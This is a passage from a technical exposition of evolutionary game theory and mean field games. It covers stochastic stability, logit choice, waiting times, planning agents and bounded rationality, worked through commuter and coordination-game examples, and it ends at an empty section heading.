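Because mistakes are always possible, a finite population eventually visits every state, and the effect of its starting state fades. Suppose two populations follow the same rules independently from different starting states. At some point they will be in the same state, and from then on their futures have the same probabilities. Both therefore approach the same long-run distribution, which gives the probability of finding the population in each state at a distant date. As Sandholm explains, it also gives the share of time the population spends in each state.

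A state is stochastically stable if it keeps positive long-run probability as the rate of mistakes goes to zero. Foster and Young introduced the idea in 1990, using random shocks to the population as a whole. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, derived the shocks from mistakes by individual agents.

### Counting mistakes

Strategy 2 is the better choice once more than a third of the population uses it. With ten agents, the population therefore needs four mistakes to leave strategy 1, after which the remaining agents switch through ordinary revisions, and seven mistakes to leave strategy 2. If agents make mistakes at rate ε, the probabilities of these two transitions are roughly proportional to ε⁴ and ε⁷. When ε is small, the population is far more likely to leave strategy 1 than to leave strategy 2, so strategy 2 is stochastically stable.

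If agents revise one at a time, we can calculate the exact long-run odds of the two states in which everyone uses the same strategy. In the long run, moves from k to k + 1 users of strategy 2 must be as frequent as moves back. Multiplying these balance conditions from k = 0 to k = 9 shows that the state with everyone on strategy 2 is ((1 − ε)/ε)³ times as likely as the state with everyone on strategy 1, or 729 times as likely when ε is 0.1. With 100 agents, it takes 34 mistakes to escape the strategy 1 state and 67 to escape the strategy 2 state, so the exponent is 33 and the odds rise to about 3 × 10³¹.

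Here the surviving strategy also pays more, but it survives because it is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better reply to an evenly split population. The risk-dominant strategy survives in any two-strategy game with equally likely mistakes. Mailath gives an example in which it leaves everyone worse off. Workers in a firm form random teams. Low effort always earns 3, while high effort earns 8 if the whole team works hard and nothing otherwise. In teams of two, high effort is the better choice when more than 37.5% of the workforce works hard. This is less than half, so high effort is stochastically stable. In teams of three, both of a worker's partners must work hard, so the square of that share must exceed 0.375. The share must then be above about 61%, and low effort is stochastically stable instead. The payoffs are the same, but a larger team is more likely to include someone who chooses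 low effort.

### Trees of transitions

With three or more equilibria, comparing pairs isn't enough, because the easiest way from one to another may pass through a third. Sandholm uses a version of the coordination game with a third strategy that earns 3x₃. If two matched agents who both play i earn aᵢ each, moving the population from i to j requires a share aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) of agents to switch to j by mistake. Going from strategy 1 to strategy 3 takes a quarter of the population, and going from 3 to 2 takes three-fifths.

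A tree for an equilibrium has one arrow out of each of the other equilibria, and every path of arrows ends at that equilibrium. The tree's total is the number of mistakes needed to make all the moves its arrows represent. The equilibrium that has the tree with the smallest total is stochastically stable.

| Everyone ends on | Cheapest tree | Mistakes, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 → 3 → 1 | 2/5 + 3/4 = 1.15 |
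| Strategy 2 | 1 → 3 → 2 | 1/4 + 3/5 = 0.85 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 → 3 and 2 → 3 | 1/4 + 2/5 = 0.65 |

The method works because an equilibrium's long-run probability is proportional to a sum over its trees, where each term is the product of a tree's transition probabilities. That product is roughly ε raised to the number of mistakes in the tree, so as ε shrinks, the tree with the fewest mistakes outweighs all the others.

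The number of trees grows quickly with the number of equilibria. Sandholm points to Ellison's shortcut, which compares how hard an equilibrium is to leave with how hard it is to reach. In this example, leaving strategy 3 takes mistakes by at least three-fifths of the population, and reaching it from anywhere else takes mistakes by at most two-fifths, so strategy 3 survives. The shortcut doesn't give an answer in every game.

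Occasional mistakes do not always select a single equilibrium. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) describes a game between two populations in which a whole group of states can be stochastically stable. The populations move among these states even when no agent makes a mistake, and most of the states are not Nash equilibria.

### The long-run distribution under logit choice

In a potential game with logit choice, the long-run distribution has a simple formula at every noise level. Let s be a complete list of which agent uses which strategy, and let s′ be the same list after one agent has switched from i to j. Her payoffs πᵢ and πⱼ depend only on what the others are doing, so they are the same in both lists. In the long run, moves from s to s′ are as frequent as moves back if the probabilities μ satisfy

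μ(s) exp(πⱼ/η)/Z = μ(s′) exp(πᵢ/η)/Z,

where Z is the sum in the logit formula and cancels. The ratio μ(s′)/μ(s) is then exp((πⱼ − πᵢ)/η). In a potential game, πⱼ − πᵢ is the change in the potential P, so one distribution satisfies all these conditions at once:

μ(s) is proportional to exp(P(s)/η).

Blume shows that without a potential the conditions contradict each other, because following them around a closed loop of switches would give a ratio other than one between a state and itself.

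To get the probability of a population state x, we have to count the lists that produce the same shares. In a large population there are roughly exp(−N Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ) of them, and P is about N times the potential f(x) used earlier. The probability of x is therefore roughly proportional to

exp((N/η) [f(x) − η Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ]).

The expression in square brackets is the adjusted potential that rises along every path of the logit dynamic. The mean dynamic climbs to the nearest peak, while the long-run distribution concentrates on the highest peak as N grows. The commuter example has only one peak, and its curvature gives the same variance as the earlier calculation from the switching rates.

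In the coordination game, the potential has a peak of ½ where everyone plays strategy 1 and a peak of 1 where everyone plays strategy 2. The second state is therefore exp(N/(2η)) times as likely as the first, which is about 500 million times with N = 10 agents and a noise level of η = 0.25.

### How long is the long run?

These odds say nothing about how soon the population leaves the worse equilibrium. If everyone starts on strategy 1 and one revision in ten is a mistake, the average wait until strategy 2 becomes the better choice is as follows:

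| Number of agents | Average wait, in revision intervals |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34 |
| 50 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 760 million |

A hundred agents who revise once a day would wait about two million years for the switch to strategy 2. The wait grows exponentially with N because a fixed share of the population must be in error at the same time. When mistakes are rarer, the odds favour strategy 2 more strongly, but the wait is longer. If the rate of mistakes falls over time, or the population keeps growing, the switch may never happen. Sandholm concludes that, except over very long horizons, modellers may do better with predictions that depend on the starting point.

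Local interaction can greatly shorten the wait, as Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose 100 agents stand in a ring and each plays only with her two neighbours. An agent with one neighbour on each strategy earns 1 on average from strategy 2 and ½ from strategy 1, so she chooses strategy 2. When everyone uses strategy 1, a single mistake can therefore spread. If one of the mistaken agent's neighbours revises before she does, that neighbour also chooses strategy 2. Each of them now has a neighbour using strategy 2, so both keep it, and the block grows by about two agents per revision interval. Even if only one revision in 1,000 is a mistake, the whole ring switches within about 65 intervals on average. Returning to strategy 1 is much harder, because an agent prefers it only if both her neighbours use it.

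On a square lattice, an agent chooses strategy 2 only if at least two of her four neighbours use it. A single mistake is therefore not enough to spread it, but a square block of four agents using strategy 2 will keep using it, and the block can grow through further single mistakes. The number of simultaneous mistakes required doesn't rise with the population. The shape of the network affects how quickly a strategy wins, but Blume shows that under logit choice it doesn't affect which strategy wins in a two-strategy coordination game.

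Substantial noise also speeds up the move to strategy 2, even when everyone interacts with everyone, as Kreindler and Young (2013) argued for logit choice. Above a noise level of 0.32, the coordination game has no equilibrium near strategy 1, so the population no longer has to wait for a rare coincidence. At a noise level of 0.35, the mean dynamic goes from nobody on strategy 2 to 90% in about 12 revision intervals, and a large population takes about that long, regardless of its size.

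This remedy works best when one strategy is clearly better. If strategy 2's payoff were only 10% higher than strategy 1's, the noise level would have to exceed about 0.44 to remove the worse equilibrium. At that level, about 13% of agents would still use strategy 1, compared with less than 1% here.

### Which mistakes do agents make?

Equally likely mistakes and logit choice both favour strategy 2 in the coordination game. Sandholm proves that, with two strategies and payoffs linear in the shares, all models of mistakes select the same equilibrium if the chance of a mistake depends only on the payoff lost and does not rise with that loss. With nonlinear payoffs, the equilibrium selected can depend on the type of mistake.

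In Sandholm's example, hunting hare always earns 2, and hunting stag earns cx², where x is the share of stag hunters. The third type of error in the table, probit choice, adds normally distributed shocks to the payoffs.

| Value of c | Equally likely mistakes | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| 5.75 | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 7 | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| 8.5 | Stag | Stag | Stag |

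At c = 7, stag becomes the better choice once a share x = 0.53 of the population plays it. Leaving the hare equilibrium therefore takes mistakes by 53% of agents, while leaving the stag equilibrium takes mistakes by 47%, so hare is harder to leave if only the number of mistakes matters. But the first agents to abandon stag lose 5 each, while the first to abandon hare lose only 2. Under logit choice, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, so stag is harder to leave even though fewer agents have to err. Probit choice makes these mistakes rarer still, so the surviving equilibrium switches to stag at a lower value of c.

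*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) took the objection much further. In its example, two users of strategy 1 earn 8 each when paired, and two users of strategy 2 earn 6 each. If the pair uses different strategies, the user of strategy 1 earns 0 and the user of strategy 2 earns 4. Mistakes by 40% of the population are enough to move it away from strategy 1, but moving it away from strategy 2 takes 60%, so strategy 2 survives when mistake rates are equal.

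But agents who earn 8, the most the game offers, have little reason to experiment. Suppose agents make mistakes at rate ε^α while strategy 1 is the better choice, and at rate ε otherwise. The probability of escape is then about ε^(0.4αN) from the strategy 1 equilibrium and ε^(0.6N) from the strategy 2 equilibrium. If α is greater than 1.5, strategy 1 survives instead. For example, if ε is one in 100, the mistake rate while strategy 1 is better has to be below one in 1,000.

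Bergin and Lipman proved that the problem is general. For any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes, even one that puts all its weight on the worst strict equilibrium, some set of small mistake rates that vary from state to state brings long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to it. The rates must shrink at different speeds. If mistakes are always three times as common in one state as in another, the count of mistakes still determines the outcome in the limit.

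The theorem still leaves some predictions more plausible than others, but a prediction is only as good as its account of why agents err. In the paper's own example, a mistake lowers an agent's payoff by 4 when everyone uses strategy 1 and by 6 when everyone uses strategy 2. Agents who avoid mistakes that lose them more, as under logit choice, therefore err less when everyone uses strategy 2, whereas agents who experiment when they are dissatisfied err less when everyone uses strategy 1. Both accounts are reasonable, and they can select opposite equilibria. Choosing between them requires measuring how people err, which laboratory experiments have begun to do.

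Which equilibrium survives also depends on how agents learn about payoffs. Sandholm cites models in which agents judge each strategy by its payoff in a single round of matches rather than its expected payoff. In these models, the equilibrium with the highest payoff survives instead of the risk-dominant one.

### Many agents or few mistakes

Stochastic stability lets the rate of mistakes go to zero in a population of fixed size. One could instead hold the rate of mistakes fixed while the population grows, and then reduce that rate. With two strategies, both orders select the same equilibrium for the broad class of rules in Sandholm's theorem, which includes logit choice, but for imitation they can select completely different equilibria.

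Sandholm illustrates this with a game in which two agents with the same strategy earn 1 each. If their strategies differ, the agent using the first strategy earns 2 and the agent using the second earns 3. In the only equilibrium, two-thirds of the population uses the second strategy. Agents copy others at a rate that rises with the payoff of the strategy they copy, and they also switch at random at a small rate ε.

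If N grows first, the long-run distribution concentrates near the rest point of the mean dynamic, which approaches the equilibrium as ε falls. If ε vanishes first, everyone ends up on the second strategy, and this state is not an equilibrium. As with the imitating drivers earlier, chance eventually puts everyone on the same strategy. Here only a random switch can end this, so when such switches are rare enough, the population spends most of its time with everyone on the same strategy.

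With 100 agents, the population spends about 5% of its time in that uniform state when ε is 10⁻⁵ and 83% when ε is 10⁻⁷. Larger populations need a much smaller ε to spend most of their time there, because they reach a uniform state by chance much less often. Sandholm therefore considers the large-population limit the better guide for economic behaviour, where random switches are not that rare. The choice is less clear in biology, where mutation rates can be very low.

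## What changes when agents have their own states and plan ahead?

In the games so far, agents in the same population differ only in the strategy they use. Many decisions also depend on an agent's own circumstances, such as her wealth, health or position, and affect those circumstances later. *Dynamic population games* (Elokda, Censi and Bolognani, 2021) gives the example of a bird deciding whether to fight over prey. Its hunger influences the decision, and the outcome influences how hungry it will be next.

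A mean field game describes a very large number of agents who plan ahead. Each agent has her own state, which changes over time and which she can influence. Because she is too small to affect the population, she takes as given how its distribution over states evolves when she plans.

Elokda and colleagues trace such models back to Jovanovic and Rosenthal, who proved in 1988 that "anonymous sequential games" have a stationary equilibrium. In this equilibrium, every agent plans optimally and the distribution of states stays constant, although individuals keep moving between states. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and, independently, Lasry and Lions (2007) developed the continuous-time theory now called mean field games, borrowing the idea of the average field from physics.

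### Two linked equations

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, use a moving crowd as a typical example. Suppose people walk along a corridor and each chooses her speed. At position z, where the crowd has density m, a walker earns R(z, m) per unit of time, which is lower in crowded places. Walking at speed a costs her a²/2 in effort, and random disturbances of strength ν push her back and forth. Let u(z, t) be the value of being at z at time t, meaning the highest total payoff she can expect from then until the end. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, give the general equations, which in this case become

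−∂u/∂t = R(z, m) + ½(∂u/∂z)² + ν ∂²u/∂z²

∂m/∂t = −∂(m ∂u/∂z)/∂z + ν ∂²m/∂z².

The first is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. As time passes, a walker's remaining value falls by what she earns now, plus her net gain from walking at the best speed, plus the effect of the disturbances. Her best speed is ∂u/∂z, so she walks towards higher value, and faster where value rises more steeply. We solve this equation backwards in time because value is known only at the end, when nothing remains to plan.

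The second is a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the crowd's density changes when everyone walks at the best speed and the disturbances spread people out. The density is known at the start, so this equation is solved forwards in time. The two equations must be solved together, because the best speeds depend on the future crowd, which in turn depends on those speeds.

### The finite-state version

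Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2012), in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, replaced the corridor with a finite list of states. They let agents minimise costs, but the equations are easier to compare with population games when written in payoffs. An agent in state i earns Fᵢ(x), where x is the list of shares of the population in each state. She chooses the rates ρᵢⱼ at which she moves to other states, and pays a cost cᵢ(ρᵢ) that depends on these rates. If vᵢ is the value of being in state i, then

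−v̇ᵢ = Fᵢ(x) + max { Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ) − cᵢ(ρᵢ) }

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where the maximum is over all non-negative rates. The shares are given at time 0 and the values at the final time T. The second equation is the mean dynamic from the earlier sections, except that the switch rates now come from future values instead of current payoffs.

A mean field equilibrium is a population path and a policy that produce each other. Given a guessed path, solving the first equation backwards gives everyone's best policy, and solving the second forwards gives the path that this policy produces. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this procedure, where the new path is the same as the guess. Laurière and colleagues call the two requirements optimality (the policy is best given the path) and consistency (the path results from the policy), and they correspond to Mailath's two "heroic assumptions". Gomes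 and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the cost of moving is convex and grows faster than in proportion to the rates, so that agents never move infinitely fast.

The commuters fit this model if a driver's state is the route she currently uses and switching takes effort. Let a switch rate of ρ cost qρ²/2 per unit of time, and let D be the value of being on route A minus the value of being on B. When D is positive, drivers on B switch to A at rate D/q. With a long horizon and x below 0.8, D turns out to be

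D = (0.8 − x) √(10q/(1 − x)).

This is because f(x) + (1 − x)D²/(2q) stays constant along the path, where f(x) = 8x − 5x² − 20 is the potential, and the drivers end up at x = 0.8 with D = 0.

At an even split, route A is 3 minutes faster, but D is 1.34 when q is 1 and 6 when q is 20. When switching is easy (q = 1), other drivers soon fill route A, so the saving is brief and worth little. When switching is hard (q = 20), traffic adjusts slowly and a driver can enjoy the saving for longer. Myopic drivers would respond to the same 3 minutes in both cases.

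### One equilibrium or several

Lasry and Lions found a condition, now called monotonicity, under which a mean field game has only one equilibrium. In the finite-state version, suppose the population affects payoffs only through F(x), not through the cost of moving. Gomes and colleagues then require

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ −γ|x − y|²

for some positive γ and all population states x and y. This is the inequality that defines contractive games, with a margin added. The final payoffs must be contractive too, but need no margin.

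To see why this rules out a second equilibrium, suppose two equilibria start from the same state, one with path x and values v, the other with path y and values w. Then (x − y)·(v − w) is zero at the start. The condition on F makes it rise whenever the paths differ, but the condition on final payoffs means it can't be positive at the end, so the two paths must be identical. The commuters satisfy both conditions if their final payoffs are also negative travel times.

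The coordination game doesn't satisfy the condition, and foresight can make its outcome less predictable. Suppose the cost of switching is ρ²/2, the horizon is long, and 70% of the population uses strategy 1. The same kind of calculation gives an equilibrium path on which everyone expects strategy 2 to take over. Being on strategy 2 is then worth 1.38 more than being on strategy 1, so agents switch to it although it currently earns less. On another path, everyone expects strategy 1 to take over, and being on strategy 1 is worth 1.05 more than being on strategy 2.

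Myopic agents move to strategy 2 whenever more than a third of the population uses it. When agents plan ahead, a path to strategy 2 exists from every starting state, even one where nobody uses it. However, a path to strategy 1 also exists until two-thirds of the population uses strategy 2. Planning therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that the population will leave the worse equilibrium, in which everyone uses strategy 1.

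Gomes and colleagues also showed that, under monotonicity, the population in the middle of the game approaches a unique stationary distribution as the horizon lengthens, provided the differences between values stay bounded. The result concerns the middle because the early part of the path still depends on the starting state, and near the end agents stop making moves that would take too long to benefit them.

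### Common noise and the master equation

So far, any random events have affected agents independently, so they average out in a large population and everyone can foresee the population's path. A recession or a snowstorm affects everyone at once, so it doesn't average out. With such common noise, the population's path is random, and an agent needs a plan for every distribution that might arise.

Her value therefore becomes a function Uᵢ(x, z, t) of her own state i, the whole distribution x, a shared random variable z such as the weather, and time. If payoffs are Fᵢ(x, z) and moving costs qρ²/2, this function satisfies

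−∂Uᵢ/∂t = Fᵢ(x, z) + ½ Σⱼ ([Uⱼ − Uᵢ]₊)²/q + Σₖ ẋₖ ∂Uᵢ/∂xₖ + β ∂²Uᵢ/∂z²,

where β is the strength of the common noise. This is the master equation. The third term on the right is the change in value as the population moves, and the fourth comes from random changes in z. The rates ẋₖ depend on how everyone else responds, and so on U as well.

With two routes, x is a single number and the equation is manageable. The formula for D above solves a version of it without noise, since it gives the advantage of route A for every x. The number of possible distributions grows rapidly with the number of states. If wealth has 100 levels, there are about 43 trillion possible distributions even if each level's share must be a multiple of 10%. If wealth is continuous, the distribution has infinitely many dimensions. Moll and Ryzhik report that the master equation is nicknamed the "Monster equation".

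In most economic applications, households care about the distribution of wealth only because it affects a few prices, such as wages and interest rates. Moll and Ryzhik point out that this doesn't simplify the equation if households forecast correctly, because future prices depend on the whole distribution, not just on today's prices. They consider it unrealistic that households solve such a problem.

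### How the two kinds of game differ

| | Population game | Mean field game |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | One option, such as a route, which an agent reconsiders from time to time | A policy, which specifies what to do in each state at each time |
| Foresight | Usually none, since agents respond to current payoffs | A correct forecast of how the population will change |
| Information | From two current payoffs to all of them, depending on the rule | The payoff function, the starting distribution and everyone else's policy |
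| Equilibrium | A population state in which every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff | A policy and a population path that are consistent with each other |
| Convergence | Whether the population approaches an equilibrium | Whether the equilibrium path settles down |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the policy in a mean field game is usually computed once, in advance, and used throughout. This policy is optimal but may be complicated, while revision protocols are simple and need no coordination in time. Their comparison understates one advantage of planning. Without common noise, an agent who has worked out the population's path needs to observe only her own state and the time.

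The deepest difference from population games is in convergence. Agents in a mean field game are in equilibrium from the first moment, even while the population is changing rapidly. The equations don't explain how the agents came to share the same correct forecast, and explaining that requires a separate theory of learning. Nash's mass-action interpretation was meant to fill the same kind of gap for ordinary equilibrium.

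Population games and mean field games overlap. Laurière and colleagues include "static" mean field games, in which each agent makes a single choice, and these are essentially population games. In one example, people choose where on a beach to put their towels. They want to be close to an ice cream stall but away from the crowd, so a place at distance d from the stall, where the density of towels is m, has a payoff of −d − ln m. In equilibrium all places have the same payoff, so the density falls with distance in proportion to exp(−d).

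### From planning back to simple rules

Barreiro-Gomez and Park (2025), in *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games*, connected the two theories by asking which revision protocol is best for the agents who use it. An agent's state is her current strategy. She maximises her total payoff up to time T plus a final payoff of F(x(T)), minus a switching cost of qᵢⱼρᵢⱼ²/2 per unit of time. Raising the switch rate from i to j slightly gains her vⱼ − vᵢ per unit of the rate and costs her qᵢⱼρᵢⱼ. The best rate makes the two equal:

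ρᵢⱼ = [vⱼ − vᵢ]₊ / qᵢⱼ.

The optimal rule therefore compares strategies in pairs, as Smith's rule does, but uses their future values instead of their current payoffs. When the horizon shrinks to zero, only the final payoff remains, so v equals F and the rule becomes myopic. The cost weights then determine which dynamic results.

| Cost weight qᵢⱼ | Meaning | Dynamic with zero horizon |
|---|---|---|
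| 1 | All switches are equally costly | Smith |
| 1/xⱼ | Switching to a rare strategy is expensive | Replicator |
| xᵢ | Leaving a rare strategy is cheap | Projection |

While every strategy is in use, the projection dynamic changes each strategy's share in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the unweighted average payoff of all strategies, regardless of how many agents use each one. The replicator dynamic weights each change by the strategy's current share, which suits situations where agents learn a strategy from its users and have trouble finding users of a rare one.

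The limit depends on the final payoff being equal to F. If agents received nothing at the end, values would go to zero as the horizon shrinks, and nobody would switch. Myopic agents therefore behave as if current payoffs reflected all future payoffs, which is different from not caring about the future.

The optimal rule satisfies positive correlation, but with values in place of payoffs, so Σᵢ ẋᵢvᵢ is positive whenever the shares are changing. The population can move against current payoffs, as it does on the path to strategy 2 in the coordination game. Barreiro-Gomez and Park proved that if the game is contractive with a margin and every strategy is in use at the Nash equilibrium, the state at time T/2 approaches that equilibrium as T grows. The theorem also requires cost weights that vary smoothly over all population states, so it covers the planning version of Smith's rule but not that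 of the replicator dynamic, whose weight becomes infinite as a strategy dies out.

Standard rock-paper-scissors is contractive without a margin, so the theorem doesn't apply. But in a simulation over six time units, agents who followed the optimal rule with all weights equal to 1 settled faster and oscillated less than those who followed Smith's rule. A linear calculation near the equal split explains the difference. Under Smith's rule, small deviations circle the equilibrium and shrink only through effects too small for the linear calculation to capture. When agents plan over a long horizon, the deviations shrink at a rate of about 0.93 per unit of time, which reduces them by a factor of more than 500 per circuit. Each strategy's value leads its current payoff by an eighth of a cycle, so agents start leaving rock before paper becomes common, whereas agents who see smoothed payoffs react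 too late.

This improvement requires a lot of knowledge and computation. Barreiro-Gomez and Park acknowledge that agents must know the whole payoff function. To compute the path for rock-paper-scissors, they used the path under Smith's rule as a first guess and solved the two equations in turn for 6,000 rounds, moving the guess only a thousandth of the way towards the new path each time. An engineer who programs delivery robots or power grids could do this in advance. The rule is much less plausible as a description of people than the myopic rules it improves on.

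### States without a forecast

Agents can take their own states into account without predicting the population's path. In the dynamic population games of Elokda and colleagues, agents have fixed types and changing states, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. To evaluate an action, an agent adds its immediate reward to the discounted expected value of her next state. She assumes that the population will stay as it is and that she will follow the current policy after this action.

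Suppose heavy traffic is tiring. A driver who takes route A is tired the next day with probability ½, while one who takes B is always rested. A tired day is as bad as 4 extra minutes of driving, and she counts tomorrow's minutes at 90% of today's. The expected tiredness from taking A is therefore as bad as 0.9 × ½ × 4 = 1.8 extra minutes today. If x is the share of drivers who take A, the two routes are equally good when 12 + 10x + 1.8 = 20, so 62% of drivers take A and 31% are tired on any given day. If drivers ignored tomorrow, 80% would take A and 40% would be tired.

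This is a stationary equilibrium, because no driver gains by changing her action and the share of tired drivers stays constant. It is enough to check one decision at a time, because if no single deviation from the policy benefits a driver while the population stays constant, a series of deviations won't benefit her either.

Elokda and colleagues showed that the stationary equilibria of such a game are exactly the Nash equilibria of an ordinary population game. In the example, rested drivers form one population and tired drivers another, and both choose between A and B. A third, artificial population has the strategies "rested" and "tired", and the payoff to each is the rate at which its share is growing.

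The artificial population, whose members make no decisions, ensures that the condition for Nash equilibrium also requires the distribution of states to be constant. Let d be the current distribution of states and d′ the distribution after everyone has acted once. Its payoffs are proportional to d′ − d. By the inequality form of Nash equilibrium, moving from d to d′ must not raise the total payoff, so (d′ − d)·(d′ − d) ≤ 0. The left-hand side is a sum of squares, so d′ must equal d.

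The reduction lets researchers use ordinary revision protocols for agents with states. Policies change according to a rule such as best response, while agents' states change at their own speed. If the rule has Nash stationarity, the rest points of the combined system are exactly the stationary equilibria. The reduction also keeps the model small, because all agents of the same type share one policy. With 20 states and two actions, that policy is 20 probabilities, whereas there are about a million deterministic policies.

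The population may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose there are two states, every agent moves to the other state each day, and 70% start in the first. The share in the first state then alternates between 70% and 30% and never reaches the stationary 50%. This failure disappears if agents move at independent random times. Agents also misjudge the future whenever the population is changing, because they assume it will stay the same. Elokda and colleagues defend this assumption for epidemics, where people may sensibly react to current infections because the long-run state, which often has no infections, is too distant to matter.

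Like the mean dynamic, these equations replace random individual changes with expected ones. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games* (Grassi, 2026) justifies this step for agents who have individual states and also revise their policies. One application is a scheme in which people pay for shared resources with tokens, and each person's state is her token balance. The paper uses Kurtz's theorem to prove that, as the population grows, the shares of agents in each combination of state and policy approach the solution of the deterministic equations. In simulations, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for agents without states.

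## How is bounded rationality built into mean field games?

In a standard mean field equilibrium, every agent finds the best policy and correctly predicts how the population will move. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions by letting agents misjudge the value of their options, plan only a few steps ahead or predict the future incorrectly. Agents may also act cautiously because they don't know how the population is distributed at the start.

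### Errors now and errors later

An agent who plans must put a value on the situation each choice leads to, and that value depends on how well she expects to choose later. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of calculating this value.

Time moves in steps. An agent in state i who takes action a at time t receives a reward r, which may depend on the population's distribution xₜ, and moves to state j with probability pᵢⱼ. The value of the action is

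Qₜ(i, a) = r(i, a, xₜ) + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(a, xₜ) Vₜ₊₁(j),

where Vₜ₊₁(j) is the value of being in state j at the next step. In all three versions she uses logit choice, so her probability π(i, a) of taking action a is proportional to exp(Qₜ(i, a)/η). The versions differ only in V.

| Equilibrium | Value V(j) of the next state | What the agent assumes about her later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Σₐ π(j, a) Q(j, a) | She will make errors, as she does now |
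| Boltzmann | maxₐ Q(j, a) | She will choose perfectly |
| Entropy-regularised | η ln Σₐ exp(Q(j, a)/η) | She will choose noisily, and gains η times the entropy of her choice |

Let X(π) be the population path that results when everyone follows policy π, and let C turn values into logit choice probabilities. The three equilibria are the solutions of

π = C(Q^π(X(π), π)), π = C(Q*(X(π))) and π = C(Q̃(X(π))),

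where Q^π, Q* and Q̃ are the values calculated with the first, second and third rows of the table. As noise vanishes, all three approach ordinary mean field equilibrium, and with very large noise they all approach random choice.

Between these extremes they can differ considerably. Suppose both commuting routes end at a roundabout with five exits, only one of which leads to work. A wrong exit on route A adds 4 minutes. On route B it leads onto a motorway and adds 20 minutes, so almost nobody takes it. At a noise level of 2, 35% of drivers on A take a wrong exit, so the average delay on A is 1.4 minutes. These figures are the same in all three versions, because drivers have no later choice to make. But the versions differ in how drivers value the roundabout when they choose a route.

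| Equilibrium | Value of A's roundabout, in minutes | Share on A | Actual minutes on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | −1.4 | 59% | 19.3 |
| Boltzmann | 0 | 66% | 20.0 |
| Entropy-regularised | +0.9 | 71% | 20.5 |

Quantal response drivers know that they may take a wrong exit, so fewer of them choose A. Boltzmann drivers expect to take the right exit every time, so their trips regularly take longer than they expect. Entropy-regularised drivers accept a longer trip on A because they can be careless at its roundabout but need to pay full attention at B's. This makes sense if the entropy term represents saved effort, but it would be an odd way to model drivers who simply misread road signs.

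Eich and colleagues prove that the quantal response version is a first-order approximation of the entropy-regularised one. The approximation treats the entropy bonus as a constant, which would cancel out if the bonus were the same in every state. In the example, the bonus is worth 2.3 minutes at A's roundabout and almost nothing at B's.

Their simulations include an epidemic in which 10% of agents start out infected and each agent can choose to quarantine, and a repeated rock-paper-scissors game with unequal prizes. In the epidemic, the calculations for the three versions looked similar for the first few rounds and then settled at different equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, the three equilibria coincided at very low and very high noise but differed at intermediate levels. The choice of version therefore affects the results, but the simulations can't show which version describes people.

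### Planning a few steps ahead

Agents may also look ahead only a short way. In a receding-horizon equilibrium, an agent at time t maximises her total reward from t to t + H. She takes the first action of her plan, then makes a new plan for the next H steps. Engineers use the same method, called model predictive control, to control machines.

Everyone plans like this, so the plans made at each step form a small mean field equilibrium. It starts from the distribution reached after one step of the previous equilibrium. Agents correctly forecast what the others currently plan, but they overlook that everyone will plan again at the next step, so their forecasts can be wrong from then on.

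Suppose half the commuters are on each route, and switching to A takes a one-off effort worth 10 minutes. Route A saves 3 minutes a day. A driver who counts only the first three days expects to save 9 minutes, so she stays on B. If drivers count d days, they switch until the total saving equals the effort, at d(8 − 10x) = 10, or x = 0.8 − 1/d.

| Days counted | Share on A |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50% |
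| 4 | 55% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 100 | 79% |

With a four-day horizon, the town stays at 55% indefinitely. A driver on B could save 2.5 minutes every day by switching, but each morning she counts only four days of savings, which just equal the effort of switching. Her traffic forecast is correct, so the problem is her short horizon. Eich and colleagues found a similar pattern in a randomly generated game with 100 states and 10 actions, where equilibria with shorter horizons were further from the equilibrium in which agents plan to the end.

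### Expecting the wrong future

Under rational expectations, agents' beliefs about the future match the probabilities the model produces. Moll and Ryzhik drop this assumption but keep optimisation, so their agents choose the best policy given beliefs that may be wrong.

Sometimes the population affects an agent only through a few numbers, such as wages, which Moll and Ryzhik call prices. In the commuter example, the price is the travel time on A. Let p̂(s; t) be the price that agents at time t expect for a later time s. At time t, they solve the previous section's equation for values backwards from the final time to t, with the expected payoffs Fᵢ(p̂(s; t)) in place of Fᵢ(x). They use only the switch rates for time t. The population then moves, the actual price changes, and the agents form new expectations and solve the equation again. Economists call this a temporary equilibrium. A computer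 can calculate it in a single pass through time because it doesn't have to search for a path that matches everyone's forecast.

Suppose switching at rate ρ takes effort ρ²/2 per unit of time, and the commuters expect today's travel times to last. At an even split, a driver values being on A at √6 ≈ 2.45 minutes more than being on B. With correct forecasts the figure was 1.34, because those drivers anticipate that others will soon fill route A. The naive drivers therefore switch 83% faster. They reach x = 0.8 after 0.89 units of time, when drivers with correct forecasts would have reached only x = 0.74. So a wrong forecast can speed up convergence, though these drivers spend more effort on switching than the travel time saved justifies.

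Calculating the standard equilibrium path wouldn't help one driver in this town, because the others don't follow it. Moll and Ryzhik likewise point out that the master equation's solution is the best policy only if everyone else uses it too.

Wrong expectations simplify the problem most when common noise affects everyone. Agents with rational expectations then have to solve the master equation, because people save different amounts and next year's interest rate therefore depends on who holds the wealth today. If an agent instead believes that tomorrow's prices depend only on today's prices, she needs to track only her own state, the prices and the common shock. Two prices with 100 possible levels each have 10,000 combinations, compared with trillions of wealth distributions in the earlier example.

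### Which wrong beliefs?

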